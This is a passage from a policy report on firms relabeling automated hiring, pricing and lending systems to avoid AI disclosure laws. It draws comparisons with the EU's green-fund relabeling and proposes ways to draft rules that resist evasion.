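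The FTC has also used unfairness charges against a company that did not disclose its automated system. In December 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters without telling customers, and of discouraging employees from revealing it. The main charge was unfairness, because the system wrongly flagged people, whom staff then followed or confronted. Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security. An unfairness case requires substantial harm that people could not reasonably avoid, so the FTC would have to show much more than a missing notice.

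Consumer law is also hard for job applicants to use. They can't sue under the FTC's statute themselves, and although many states let consumers sue over deception, an applicant hasn't bought anything and so may not count as a consumer. Deception law is therefore most useful alongside a disclosure duty, which makes the employer give a statement that a regulator can act on if it is misleading.

### AI washing and the firm's own words

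Most deception cases about AI involve companies that claimed too much for their software, which is the opposite problem. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment advisers, announced its first two AI washing settlements in March 2024. The FTC has brought similar cases, although some concern how well a product works rather than whether it contains AI.

| Company | What it told customers | What the regulator alleged | Outcome |
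|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Its machine learning used clients' data to choose investments | It had not built this capability | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | It had never tested whether the service matched a lawyer's work | $193,000 payment |
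| Workado | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | It was 53% accurate on general text | An order to stop making claims without evidence |

When SEC examiners asked in 2021, Delphia admitted that it had not used clients' data as it claimed. The SEC found that the company nevertheless kept making the claim to the public until 2023. An examiner would have had to compare the advertising with the company's answers to see the problem.

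A vendor's advertising can contradict the label it gives regulators. Suppose a vendor sells "AI that ranks your applicants" but tells a regulator that the product is a filing aid. If the advertisement is accurate, the disclosure rule probably covers the product. If the product only files applications, as the vendor told the regulator, then the vendor has misled its customers. The vendor could try to show that both descriptions are accurate, but this becomes harder as the advertisement gets more precise.

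Because so many companies advertise AI, an investigator should give less weight to the label "AI" than to a sentence describing what the product does. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of all hiring products contain a model trained on data, and that 90% of those products and 60% of the others use the word "AI" in their marketing. Seeing the word then raises the chance that a product contains such a model from 50% to only 60%. If 40% of the products with a model and 2% of those without one claim to learn from past hiring decisions, that claim raises the chance from 50% to about 95%.

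The plaintiffs in both hiring cases used the companies' own statements. Mobley quoted Workday's promise to move candidates forward automatically. The Eightfold plaintiffs drew on the company's patent, its privacy policy and a post by one of its engineers about how the software ranks candidates "by likelihood of success". They also cited a 2013 FTC post on background checks with the words "just saying you're not a consumer reporting agency isn't enough" in its title.

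Marketing is limited as evidence because companies may exaggerate what their software does, as Delphia's case suggests. Mobley used it to get past a motion to dismiss, when the court had to assume his allegations were true, but at trial he will have to show what the software did. A vendor's brochure is also weaker evidence against its customers. It may show that the tool can reject people automatically, but the employer could have read every application and ignored the scores.

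Vendors will presumably become more careful about what they publish. But they still need to tell an employer with 1,000 applications that the software will save its recruiter from reading them. They may make that promise on sales calls instead of on their websites, and a regulator would then need a subpoena or a disgruntled customer to find out about it.

### New York's pricing notice

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act prescribes the exact wording of the disclosure. Since November 2025, a business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set her price must display this sentence near the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The business can't substitute "automated system" or "personalized offer".

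The act defines an algorithm broadly enough to cover almost any computation by fixed rules, which leaves little room to argue about whether a pricing tool is AI. Its weaker points are its exemptions for certain financial firms, insurers and some subscription discounts, and its limitation to algorithms that use personal data.

A shop could also argue about what counts as the price. It might price an item at $20 for everyone but send $4 coupons only to customers its software expects to leave. Some customers would then pay $16 and others $20 because of a computation on their data, but the shop could say that the price was the same for everybody. This argument looks weak because the National Retail Federation, a trade group, assumed that the act covers personalized discounts when it challenged the act in court. It complained that the notice would put customers off those discounts.

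The federation mainly argued that the state was forcing businesses to express an alarming opinion about ordinary pricing. A federal judge, Jed Rakoff, dismissed the case in October 2025, finding the required sentence plainly factual. The sentence is accurate whether an algorithm using customers' data has raised or lowered the price. The federation had a point about tone, since customers may well suspect an increase when the price has gone down, but a shop remains free to tell them they are getting a discount.

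The attorney general's most visible step so far has been an inquiry into the grocery delivery company Instacart. In January 2026, Letitia James asked the company about tests in which customers saw different prices for the same items. Instacart had said that it assigned those prices at random and didn't use personal data. If so, the act would not require a notice for them. Asking for information was a sensible place to start, because only Instacart's records can settle whether the assignment was random. The inquiry was not a finding that the company had broken the law.

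A violation carries a penalty of up to $1,000, but the attorney general must first send the business a notice and give it a chance to comply. A shop can then fix its website and pay nothing, whether it honestly misread the act or hoped not to be caught.

### Why penalties for relabeling are hard to find

None of these cases penalized a firm for relabeling a system to avoid an AI disclosure duty. The closest is probably the Dutch case against Uber, in which a court treated the company's human reviewers as a formality. Uber later incurred penalties for disobeying the court's order to explain its decisions, not for describing the reviews as human decisions. A little-noticed settlement elsewhere may have penalized relabeling, but such cases are probably rare.

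Most of the laws are too new to have produced a case about relabeling. The rules on automated decisions in Colorado, California and Connecticut don't apply until 2027. Colorado's attorney general joined xAI in asking the court to suspend the lawsuit over the state's earlier act, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. New York City's law is the main one that has been enforced for several years, and the city's inspectors looked mostly at employers that had already published audits.

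Whether a doubtful label gets tested also depends on who can bring a case. Mobley, Kistler and Bhaumik sued without waiting for an agency to agree with them, and the prospect of damages for a large group helps pay their lawyers. New York's pricing act and Colorado's new law leave enforcement to the state attorney general, whose staff must weigh a missing notice against every other kind of consumer complaint. Having a single enforcer spares firms many lawsuits over technical mistakes and means one office can interpret a new law consistently, but if that office is busy, nobody else will test the label.

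Periods for correcting a violation make a recorded penalty even less likely. If a Colorado employer describes its ranking tool as a filing aid in January 2027 and the attorney general objects two years later, the employer can usually start sending notices within the sixty-day correction period and pay no penalty. It will have avoided sending notices for two years, and the public may never learn about the dispute.

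Cases are hardest to start when the relabeling worked, because an agency that waits for complaints will get few from applicants who never learned about the software. Mobley could at least point to more than 100 rejections, some sent in the middle of the night.

Even when an agency wins, the relabeling may not appear in its records. Under a disclosure law, the agency usually has to prove only that the firm owed a notice and didn't give one. Proving why the firm described its system as it did would take longer and often add nothing to the penalty, so a sensible prosecutor would leave it out. The EU's fine for deliberate misclassification is an exception, but the rules behind it don't apply to hiring software until December 2027.

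## What the relabeling of green investment funds shows

Nobody has measured how many firms relabel their software, because most of the evidence is in the firms' internal files. Investment funds are much easier to study because they publish their names, their legal classification and most of their holdings. Since 2021, the European Union has repeatedly changed what a fund must do to count as green, so researchers can see which funds gave up a green label and whether their investments also changed.

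### A disclosure rule that became a label

The EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR), which has applied since March 2021, requires fund managers to explain how they handle environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. How much they must explain depends on which article covers the fund. According to Morningstar's *ESG fund downgrade accelerates*, Article 8 funds "promote environmental or social characteristics", while Article 9 funds have a "sustainable investment objective". Other funds fall under Article 6 and have the least to disclose.

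The articles determined what a manager had to publish about a fund and did not rate its quality. Managers chose the article themselves, so coverage was self-assessed, as it is under most AI disclosure laws. But sellers were soon calling Article 8 funds "light green" and Article 9 funds "dark green". According to Renew Europe's *Green finance reform* (2026), lawmakers had designed the regulation for transparency, but the market used it as a sustainability label. Renew Europe is the political group of the lawmaker who led the European Parliament's work on replacing the rules.

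By the end of 2022, Article 8 and 9 funds held €4.6 trillion, or 55% of the market, according to Morningstar's *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds Q4 2022* (2023). Buyers could learn very little from seeing one of the two labels on a fund when more than half the market carried one, so Article 9 was the more valuable label.

### The downgrades of 2022 and 2023

In the last quarter of 2022, managers downgraded 307 funds from Article 9 to Article 8. These funds held €175 billion, 40% of all the money in Article 9. Morningstar's UK site reported a further €99 billion for January 2023. The two sums may overlap, because *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds Q3 2023* puts the total number of downgraded funds at only about 350 by the end of March.

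The managers were reacting to two rule changes. The EU's financial markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), had clarified that an Article 9 fund should hold only sustainable investments, apart from items such as cash and hedges. Detailed reporting standards were also due to take effect in January 2023, and Sustainable Investor's *SFDR Level 2 Fuelled Article 9 Downgrades* links the downgrades to that date. A manager who had applied the Article 9 label loosely would soon have to publish figures that anyone could compare with it.

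Many of the 307 downgrades reflected honest doubt about whether the funds qualified, not an admission of exaggeration. Index funds, which copy a published list of investments, were affected most. Their share of Article 9 fell from 24% to 5% in one quarter, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Passives’ Article 9 market share shrinks in Q4 shake-up*. Many of them tracked climate benchmarks defined by the EU, and their managers didn't know whether that was enough to qualify. In April 2023 the European Commission said it was, so some managers had given up a label they were entitled to.

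In the second half of 2022, 400 funds moved up from Article 6 to Article 8, while 348 moved down from Article 9, according to Morningstar counts cited by EFAMA, the European fund industry's association. Article 8 suited both groups because it sounded green and had no minimum standard.

The reclassification also distorted the statistics. New money into Article 9 funds fell to €4 billion in the first quarter of 2023, the lowest since the regulation began, while the figure for Article 8 funds more than doubled to €25.4 billion. *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds Q1 2023* (2023) attributes much of the Article 9 slump to the downgrades. Investors who kept paying into a downgraded fund now counted as Article 8 investors, so anyone looking only at the totals might have thought that savers were losing interest in the greenest funds.

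### Rules for the words in a fund's name

A fund can also present itself as green through its name, whichever article covers it. *Fund names* (Amzallag, Brouwer and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,834 EU funds that added an ESG term to their names between 2018 and 2024. These funds attracted extra money in the quarters after the change.

In May 2024 ESMA published guidelines on fund names that use sustainability-related terms, and existing funds had until May 21, 2025 to comply. Funds whose names make stronger claims must meet stricter conditions.

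| Words in the fund's name | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| No ESG term | None |
| Transition, social or governance terms | At least 80% of investments serve the fund's environmental or social aims; no companies involved in tobacco or controversial weapons, or that violate international standards of conduct |
| Environmental or impact terms, including "ESG" itself | The same, plus limits on fossil fuels |
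| Sustainability terms | The same, plus at least 50% in sustainable investments |

The fossil fuel limits exclude any company that earns at least 1% of its revenue from coal, 10% from oil, 50% from gas or 50% from generating electricity with high emissions.

Suppose a €500 million fund with "Sustainable" in its name has 3% of its money, or €15 million, in shares of an oil producer. The manager can sell the shares and promise in the fund's investment policy not to buy similar ones, or she can keep them and take the word out of the name. The promise limits what she can buy in future, while renaming may put off customers who want a sustainable fund.

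### How many funds changed more than their names

ESMA (2025) read the notices that the 25 largest managers sent to shareholders and found 924 funds whose managers announced a change because of the guidelines. Of these, 600 changed their name and 530 changed their investment policy. If every fund made at least one of these changes, 206 made both (600 + 530 − 924), and the other 394 that changed their name, or 43% of all 924, changed only their name.

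These shares apply only to funds that announced a change. Morningstar estimated that about 30% of all the funds covered by the guidelines, or 1,450, had changed their names since January 2024. A new investment policy doesn't prove that a fund's investments changed, because some managers may already have been avoiding the companies they now promised to exclude. *Esma ESG rules prompt fund name changes* (Mitra, 2025) reports that in a separate Morningstar review of 132 funds, most strategies stayed the same despite the new names.

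About 61% of the 600 renamed funds dropped every ESG term, and almost half of those used Scored, Screened, Select, Advanced or Committed instead. The German campaign group Finanzwende accused 674 funds of using such names to get around the climate rules.

Renaming a fund "Screened" is the closest parallel here to relabeling an AI system. The portfolio can stay the same while the conditions attached to the old name no longer apply, and buyers may still think someone has removed the worst companies. ESMA said this could be a problem if managers use such words to signal ESG features. But "Screened" may also be accurate, and many index funds took the word from the index they copy, so the fund manager may not have chosen it.

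ESMA also measured how the new names changed how green the market appeared. It added up the investments that 4,017 funds held in companies over the fossil fuel limits in the second quarter of 2025. It then sorted those investments by the funds' old names and by their new ones. The figures are in billions of euros.

| Words in the fund's name | By old name | By new name |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability terms | 2.4 | 1.2 |
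| Environmental or impact terms | 15.0 | 4.7 |
| Transition, social or governance terms | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| No ESG term | 0.2 | 11.1 |
| Total | 18.7 | 18.6 |

The fossil fuel holdings of funds with environmental or sustainability terms in their names fell 66%, from €17.4 billion to €5.9 billion, but none of that fall came from selling shares. Total fossil fuel holdings stayed the same, apart from rounding.

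ESMA counts this as a success, with good reason. The guidelines aimed to make fund names accurate, and a "sustainable" fund bought today is less likely to hold shares in an oil company. A manager who drops the word and puts nothing misleading in its place has done what the regulator asked.

Funds that kept their ESG terms cut their holdings in these companies by more than 40% from April 2024, or about €5 billion, whereas funds that dropped the terms cut theirs by only about €500 million. Sustainalytics' *ESMA fund naming guidelines* also attributes sales of fossil fuel companies to the new exclusions. But ESMA acknowledges that part of the difference came from investors taking money out of the funds that kept the terms, and that the decline seems to have started before it published the final guidelines. Managers who already planned to sell also had the least reason to rename, so the guidelines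 probably had more effect on which funds kept the terms than on what the funds held.

Managers were more likely to rename a fund if they would have had to sell more of its holdings to keep the name. Each additional percentage point of a portfolio in the excluded companies raised the chance of a name change by about two percentage points. Among funds with any such holdings, those run from the United States were about 65% more likely to change their names than comparable funds run from the EU, perhaps because ESG investing had become a political liability in the United States. There was no such gap among funds without these holdings. By the third quarter of 2025, the number of funds in ESMA's sample with ESG terms in their names had fallen from 4,000 to 3,300, according to ESMA (2026).

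### DWS and claims about how decisions are made

The best-known penalties for green claims concerned how analysts did their research, which no list of holdings could reveal. DWS, a German asset manager controlled by Deutsche Bank, advertised ESG as part of its "DNA" and had a policy requiring its analysts to consider ESG factors in their research. In 2021 its former head of sustainability, Desiree Fixler, said publicly that the firm was exaggerating.

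In September 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined DWS's American subsidiary $19 million. The commission found that between 2018 and 2021 the subsidiary told clients it followed the policy but failed to put important parts of it into practice. The subsidiary neither admitted nor denied the findings. In April 2025 prosecutors in Frankfurt fined DWS a further €25 million because its claim to be a leader in ESG did not match reality.

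The DWS case resembles the dispute over nominal human review more than the dispute over fund names. DWS had said that its analysts weighed certain information before they decided, much as an employer might say that a recruiter considers every application. A fund's holdings don't show whether an analyst considered the climate, because she could consider it and still buy oil companies, or avoid them for other reasons. An insider reported the problem, and investigators then needed the firm's internal records to check her account.

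The two fines were small for a company that managed around €900 billion, although police also raided DWS and it lost its chief executive. Other fund managers had reason to think that promising less was safer.

### Greenhushing

Greenhushing is keeping quiet about green practices to avoid scrutiny. In a 2017 study, Xavier Font and colleagues audited 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District and found that their websites mentioned only about 30% of what they did for the environment. A 2022 survey of large companies by the climate consultancy South Pole found that nearly a quarter did not plan to publicize their climate targets beyond the minimum.

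Some of the 394 funds that changed only their names may have been greenhushing, because a manager can drop "ESG" from a fund's name and keep the same policy on coal. Others had been exaggerating how green they were and stopped. The name change looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking the fund's portfolio and policy.

Hiding an AI system is more like greenhushing than greenwashing, because the firm says less than it could. But greenhushing usually does less harm. A hotel that doesn't mention its solar panels loses some customers who would have liked them, but nobody loses a legal right. An applicant who never learns that software ranked her may not know she can ask for an explanation or correct her data.

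### The replacement categories

On November 19, 2026, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agreed to replace Articles 8 and 9 with product categories that have real entry conditions. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement to simplify transparency rules for sustainable financial products* (2026) confirms the date. Sustainability Online's *EU reaches agreement on new sustainability disclosure rules for financial products* (2026) describes the three categories. "Sustainable" products contribute to sustainability goals, and "transition" products invest in companies or projects on a credible path toward them. "ESG basics" products take ESG criteria into account but don't qualify for either of the other categories.

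A product in any of the three categories must invest at least 70% of its portfolio in line with its stated strategy and exclude certain harmful industries, according to *AB, finansal ürünlerde sürdürülebilirlik kurallarını sadeleştirecek*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. Only these products may make ESG claims in their names or marketing. Ashurst's *SFDR 2.0* traces the categories and the 70% threshold to the Commission's proposal of November 2025, and Morrison Foerster's *EU Sustainable Finance* says the proposal's naming rules build on ESMA's guidelines. The new threshold is lower than ESMA's 80%, so a fund at 75% would meet it but not the current one.

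Gerben-Jan Gerbrandy, the Parliament's lead negotiator, also introduced a mandatory disclaimer for products that use sustainability disclosures but don't meet the criteria for a category. The disclaimer must state that the product doesn't meet them. Some products outside the categories therefore have a small disclosure duty, and most AI disclosure laws have no equivalent.

The new boundaries will also be disputed. An oil or gas company can qualify for transition funds if it has a dated strategy in line with the Paris Agreement and puts 20% of its capital spending into activities that the EU classes as green, a share that must grow over time. Eurosif (2026), an association for sustainable finance, had warned in September that a similar test could admit companies that make a few green investments while expanding in fossil fuels.

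The categories will also be voluntary for alternative funds sold only to professional investors. Eurosif wanted a ban on sustainability terms for funds that opt out. Without one, such a fund could call itself sustainable without meeting any of the criteria. The Parliament and the Council still have to approve the deal formally. The rules will apply two years after publication, so Articles 8 and 9 will probably remain in force until about 2029.

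### How far the comparison with AI holds

Green labels attract buyers, so fund managers are tempted to claim too much. Under a disclosure law, admitting to an automated system brings duties and may put applicants off, so employers are tempted to admit too little. (In their advertising, AI vendors have the fund managers' temptation, which leads to AI washing.)

The two cases become more alike once a label has conditions attached. Let V be what a label is worth to a firm in a year and K what it costs to meet the conditions. The firm keeps the label if

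V > K

Before 2024, K was close to zero for a fund's name, and managers added ESG terms to the names of hundreds of funds. ESMA then raised K, most of all for funds with large fossil fuel holdings, which were the most likely to drop the terms. For an employer that uses hiring software, V is probably negative, because candidates in the experiments described earlier were less interested in a job when they knew about the AI. If only money mattered, every employer that could plausibly argue that it falls outside the category would do so.

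Employers do not necessarily relabel their tools more often than managers renamed their funds. A manager can leave ESMA's guidelines by deleting one word from a fund's name, but an employer in Colorado can't escape the law by deleting "AI" from its website, because the duty depends mainly on what the software does and how the employer uses it. We therefore can't use the 30% of funds that changed their names to estimate how many hiring tools have new descriptions.

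The larger difference is that outsiders can check funds more easily than hiring software. ESMA had dated notices to shareholders, monthly portfolios from a data company, and lists of fossil fuel companies from the campaign group Urgewald, while the equivalent records for hiring software are not public. The check on funds is still imperfect, because ESMA's guidelines set the revenue limits without naming the companies that exceed them. Managers draw up their own lists or buy them, so two funds can follow the same rule and exclude different companies.

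### What carries over

Despite these differences, the worst cases still tend to leave the labeled group first. Funds with more fossil fuel holdings were more likely to drop their ESG terms, so the remaining funds looked better than the original group had. The same process could explain why New York City's published audits look so good.

The table of fossil fuel holdings also shows why a regulator has to follow the same firms over time. If ESMA had compared the funds called "sustainable" in 2024 with those called "sustainable" in 2025, it would have mistaken much of the renaming for a change in investments. A city that compares this year's disclosed hiring tools with last year's could make the same mistake.

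The downgrades from Article 9 show that a change of label isn't always evasion. Hundreds of funds moved within a few months because a regulator had clarified the rules, and some turned out not to have needed to. If Colorado's final rules lead many employers to reclassify their software in early 2027, some will be avoiding a duty, but others will be applying the definition correctly for the first time. Fund managers also had much more reason than employers do to correct their labels before anyone accused them, because journalists and campaigners could compare a fund's label with its holdings.

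## Drafting disclosure rules that resist relabeling

A disclosure rule, unlike ESMA's conditions on fund names, has to cover firms that would rather avoid it. Some lawmakers have removed the terms that firms dispute. Others have kept those terms but made misclassifying a system easier to detect or more expensive.

### Giving reasons for every refusal

A firm can't escape a rule by denying that it uses AI if the rule never mentions AI. American lenders have followed such a rule since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses a loan must send an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. Under the text of the rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the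 lender can't cite only her failure to reach a qualifying score.

Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, if software scored the application, the reasons must be factors that the software scored. If a loan officer judged it, the reasons must be factors that the officer actually reviewed. If an officer settled a borderline score, the reasons must come from both stages. A lender that turns its model into a checklist or adds a reviewer therefore still owes the notice.

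American employers have no equivalent general duty, but the method would work on the earlier five-line checklist, which has a cut-off of 16 points. The commentary accepts comparing the applicant with people who only just passed. An applicant might have six years' experience, a degree and experience with the firm's main software, but no certificate. The averages below assume that the four combinations of facts worth exactly 16 points are equally common.

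| Fact | Her points | Average at the cut-off | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant experience | 6 | 8.75 | 2.75 |
| Firm's main software | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Professional certificate | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Relevant degree | 2 | 1.5 | None |
| Employment gap | 0 | −0.5 | None |

The employer would tell her that the reasons were her experience and the missing certificate. She would get the same two reasons in the same order under the original regression, so the employer gains nothing by renaming it.

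Regulation B doesn't require a lender's notice to say that software was involved or to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can just give "length of residence" as a reason. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* describes a more useful standard, which the researcher Kerry Thornhill proposed to Colorado in October 2026. For example, an applicant who learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience, against a requirement of twelve, knows what to check.

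A law triggered by the use of AI can add duties that Regulation B omits. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks in Colorado will have to tell customers about the AI, show them the data it used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. The state's Department of Law has now adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026). The two kinds of duty work well together because Regulation B entitles applicants to reasons for a refusal even if the lender successfully argues that the AI law does not cover its software.

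Giving reasons takes more work than posting a link. The employer with 1,000 applications could generate reasons automatically for the 950 people it rejected by score, but its recruiter would have to explain the 45 rejections she made herself. At three minutes each, the explanations would take her a little over two hours. Regulation B lets small lenders, those that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year, give their reasons orally.

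### What the CFPB withdrew

The CFPB published two circulars applying Regulation B to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if they use complex algorithms. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that ticking a reason on the bureau's sample form is enough only if the reason is specific and was a principal reason for the refusal.

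The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the documents that the bureau withdrew on May 12, 2025. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau's position was that it should reissue even lawful guidance only where necessary to reduce compliance burdens. But the regulation and its commentary stayed in place, so a lender with a complicated model still had the same duty, though it no longer had the circulars' clear statement of it. If the regulation had covered only "AI" as the circulars explained the term, withdrawing them might have done much more damage.

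A rule that applies whatever technology a firm uses is still open to political change. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organizations sued the bureau in October 2026 for eliminating or narrowing three other protections in Regulation B. Those changes concern discrimination rather than the notice of reasons.

Lenders can also dispute whether other triggers apply. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that a borrower refused over her rental history has different rights depending on how the lender got the record. The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties when the information came from outside the lender, which gives lenders some reason to collect rental records on their own.

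### Decisions that software takes or supports

The EU's Platform Work Directive, its 2024 law on gig work, keeps a technology trigger but makes it very wide. It covers systems that platforms use "to take or support, by electronic means," decisions that significantly affect workers, such as those on recruitment, pay and suspension (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). Coverage doesn't depend on whether the system learns from data or how much weight its output carried.

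A delivery company that used the résumé software to recruit couriers would have to tell applicants about it before recruitment began. This would apply whether the recruiter opened only the top 50 applications, used the 49% formula or read every application with the score on her screen, because the software supports her decision in each case. Once couriers started work, the company would also have to tell them the main parameters its systems use and how much each one matters.

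These duties still apply when a human reviews the decision, whereas under the GDPR human review can remove them. The directive requires a human to decide on suspensions, and the platform must still give written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. Platforms must also give the people who oversee the software enough authority to override it, and the directive protects those people from dismissal for doing so.

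A firm could try to avoid the directive by denying that it uses automated monitoring or decision-making systems, because only firms that use them count as digital labor platforms. That denial would be hard to sustain for most delivery apps, since software counts even if it only supports a decision. Subcontracting may be a more practical way to avoid the rules. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, treat it as a structural problem in German food delivery and favor requiring platforms to employ couriers directly. The directive requires governments to give subcontracted workers the same protection but lets them decide how.

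"Support" also covers some ordinary software. A shared calendar that helps a manager assign shifts arguably supports a decision about working time. This breadth is tolerable for platforms, which run on such systems anyway, but applying the same wording to every employer would produce many notices.

Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, still had no published draft the day before the deadline.

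The European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that don't, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for implementing a law on whistleblowers late. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions also worry some countries plan to weaken their existing labor laws. A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until national law implements it, so there is no real evidence yet of how platforms will respond to the wording.

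### Putting the burden of proof on the firm

Even a wide trigger leaves disputes about facts that only the firm knows. Colorado's drafts dealt with this by presuming that a system's output had influenced a decision if the two matched. Under the Platform Work Directive, if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Courts must look primarily at how she actually works, "irrespective of how the relationship is designated" in her contract. An AI disclosure law could likewise make coverage depend primarily on how a firm's software actually works, regardless of what the firm calls it.

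How useful a presumption is depends on which facts trigger it. According to *A window of opportunity at risk*, an analysis of Germany's plans, earlier drafts of the directive listed concrete signs of control, but the final version leaves the conditions to national governments. In a country with strict conditions, a courier may have to prove most of her case before the presumption applies.

A serious objection to presumptions is that they can penalize honest reviewers who kept poor records. Suppose a regulator investigates 100 employers whose software made the decisions and 100 whose recruiters did, and only 40 in each group have records showing which. If the state has to prove that software influenced the decisions, 60 employers whose software decided avoid liability. If employers have to disprove it, none of those 60 do, but 60 employers whose recruiters decided for themselves are held liable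 too.

The second group should shrink once employers know what to record. The fair approach is to apply the presumption only to decisions made after that, much as the directive applies its own presumption to existing contracts only from December 2, 2026.

Shifting the burden of proof also means the city needs fewer inspections to get employers to disclose. In the earlier cost example, the employer would disclose once the chance of detection reached 20.6%. If a presumption doubled the city's 40% chance of proving its case, that threshold would fall to about 10.3%.

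### Signed statements of non-use

A presumption has no effect until somebody opens a case. The EU's register of exempt systems also omits developers who think the law doesn't apply to them. A legislature can close this gap by requiring every firm above a certain size to file a response, even if it has nothing to report.

American tax returns work this way, asking whether the taxpayer has a foreign bank account and requiring her to sign her answers under penalty of perjury. In *United States v. Williams* (2012), a federal appeals court treated a man's false "no" as evidence that he had willfully failed to report two Swiss accounts, although he said he had paid no attention to the question. An employer can plead ignorance much more easily after staying silent than after signing a false statement.

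The questions must be about facts. A firm can evade "Do you use AI?" by relabeling its system, just as it can evade the statute. It is harder to evade "Does software decide which applications a recruiter sees?" or "What share of the applicants you rejected were never considered by a person?" The employer in the example would have to answer yes to the question about software and about 95% to the question about rejected applicants. Regulators should also follow up on some of the negative answers, which California's technology department apparently did not do.

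Vendors could also file statements listing the customers that use their automated features, which inspectors could compare with the customers' own declarations. In an experiment published in 2011, Henrik Kleven and colleagues worked with the Danish tax authority, which audited a random half of more than 40,000 taxpayers. They found almost no evasion on income that employers and banks had already reported to the state, but substantial evasion on income that taxpayers reported themselves. If a vendor listed 400 local customers that had switched on its ranking feature, and 250 of them had declared that they ranked nobody, inspectors could start with those 250.

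The Czech Republic's draft law would require platforms to register with the State Labour Inspection Office, according to *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026). Registration would give inspectors a list of platforms, but it wouldn't show whether each platform describes its software accurately.

Requiring statements wastes the time of firms that have nothing to declare. If 100,000 employers each spent ten minutes a year on one, the total would be nearly 17,000 hours, most of it spent answering no. Exempting firms below a minimum size would avoid much of this.

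### Records of what reviewers did

People in Colorado can request "meaningful human review" by someone who has training and authority, considers the relevant primary evidence and does not default to the software's output. In its *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology (Senate Bill 26-189)* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law asked the public how to tell whether a review meets this standard. In the comment that Contestability describes, Thornhill proposed requiring records, made at the time, of what the reviewer actually considered.

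For hiring, a short log would be enough if it recorded the software's output, when the recruiter saw it, how long she had the application open, her assessment before she saw the output, and her final decision. The regulator could then calculate how often she disagreed with the software. The EU's AI Act will require firms that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but these mainly record what the system did.

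Anyone who uses software to handle applications should have to keep a log. This would close the gap in Colorado's record-keeping rule.

A law shouldn't set a target for disagreement or a minimum reading time. Recruiters who have to disagree with the software in 5% of cases can pick those cases at random, and if they have to spend two minutes on each application, they can leave it open while doing something else. Logging also subjects recruiters to surveillance and requires the employer to keep data about rejected applicants, which are good reasons to delete the logs after a few years.

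### Anti-avoidance clauses in tax law

Legislators can't foresee every way a firm might relabel a system. Tax authorities have had this problem for much longer, and many countries now have a general anti-avoidance rule that cancels the tax benefit of an avoidance arrangement even when the arrangement complies with the letter of the law.

Canada has had a general rule against tax avoidance since 1988. A court asks whether a transaction produced a tax benefit, whether the taxpayer arranged it to get that benefit, and whether it defeats the purpose of the provisions the taxpayer relied on. The government must persuade the court on the last point, which is usually the hardest. Britain's 2013 rule applies to abusive arrangements, defined as those that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", so the tax authority loses if a reasonable person could defend the scheme. An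 independent panel gives an opinion before the authority uses the rule.

The record is mixed. Between 2005 and 2023, the Supreme Court of Canada decided six cases under the rule, and the government won four. In one of the two cases the government lost, in 2005, the court stressed that taxpayers need certainty and predictability. Britain's panel has nearly always sided with the tax authority, but it published its first opinion, on a scheme that rewarded employees in gold bullion, four years after the rule began. These cases are little help in measuring deterrence, because nobody can count the schemes that advisers decided not to sell.

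The main objection to an anti-avoidance rule is that it is vague, and this objection is stronger for disclosure than for tax. A tax authority can calculate how much a scheme saved, but a hiring manager may rename a tool for several reasons at once, with no specific saving to calculate. A disclosure law would work better if it depended on what changed for applicants rather than on motive. The duty to disclose would continue if the renamed tool still determined which 50 applications the recruiter opened, but would end if she now read every application without the tool's scores.

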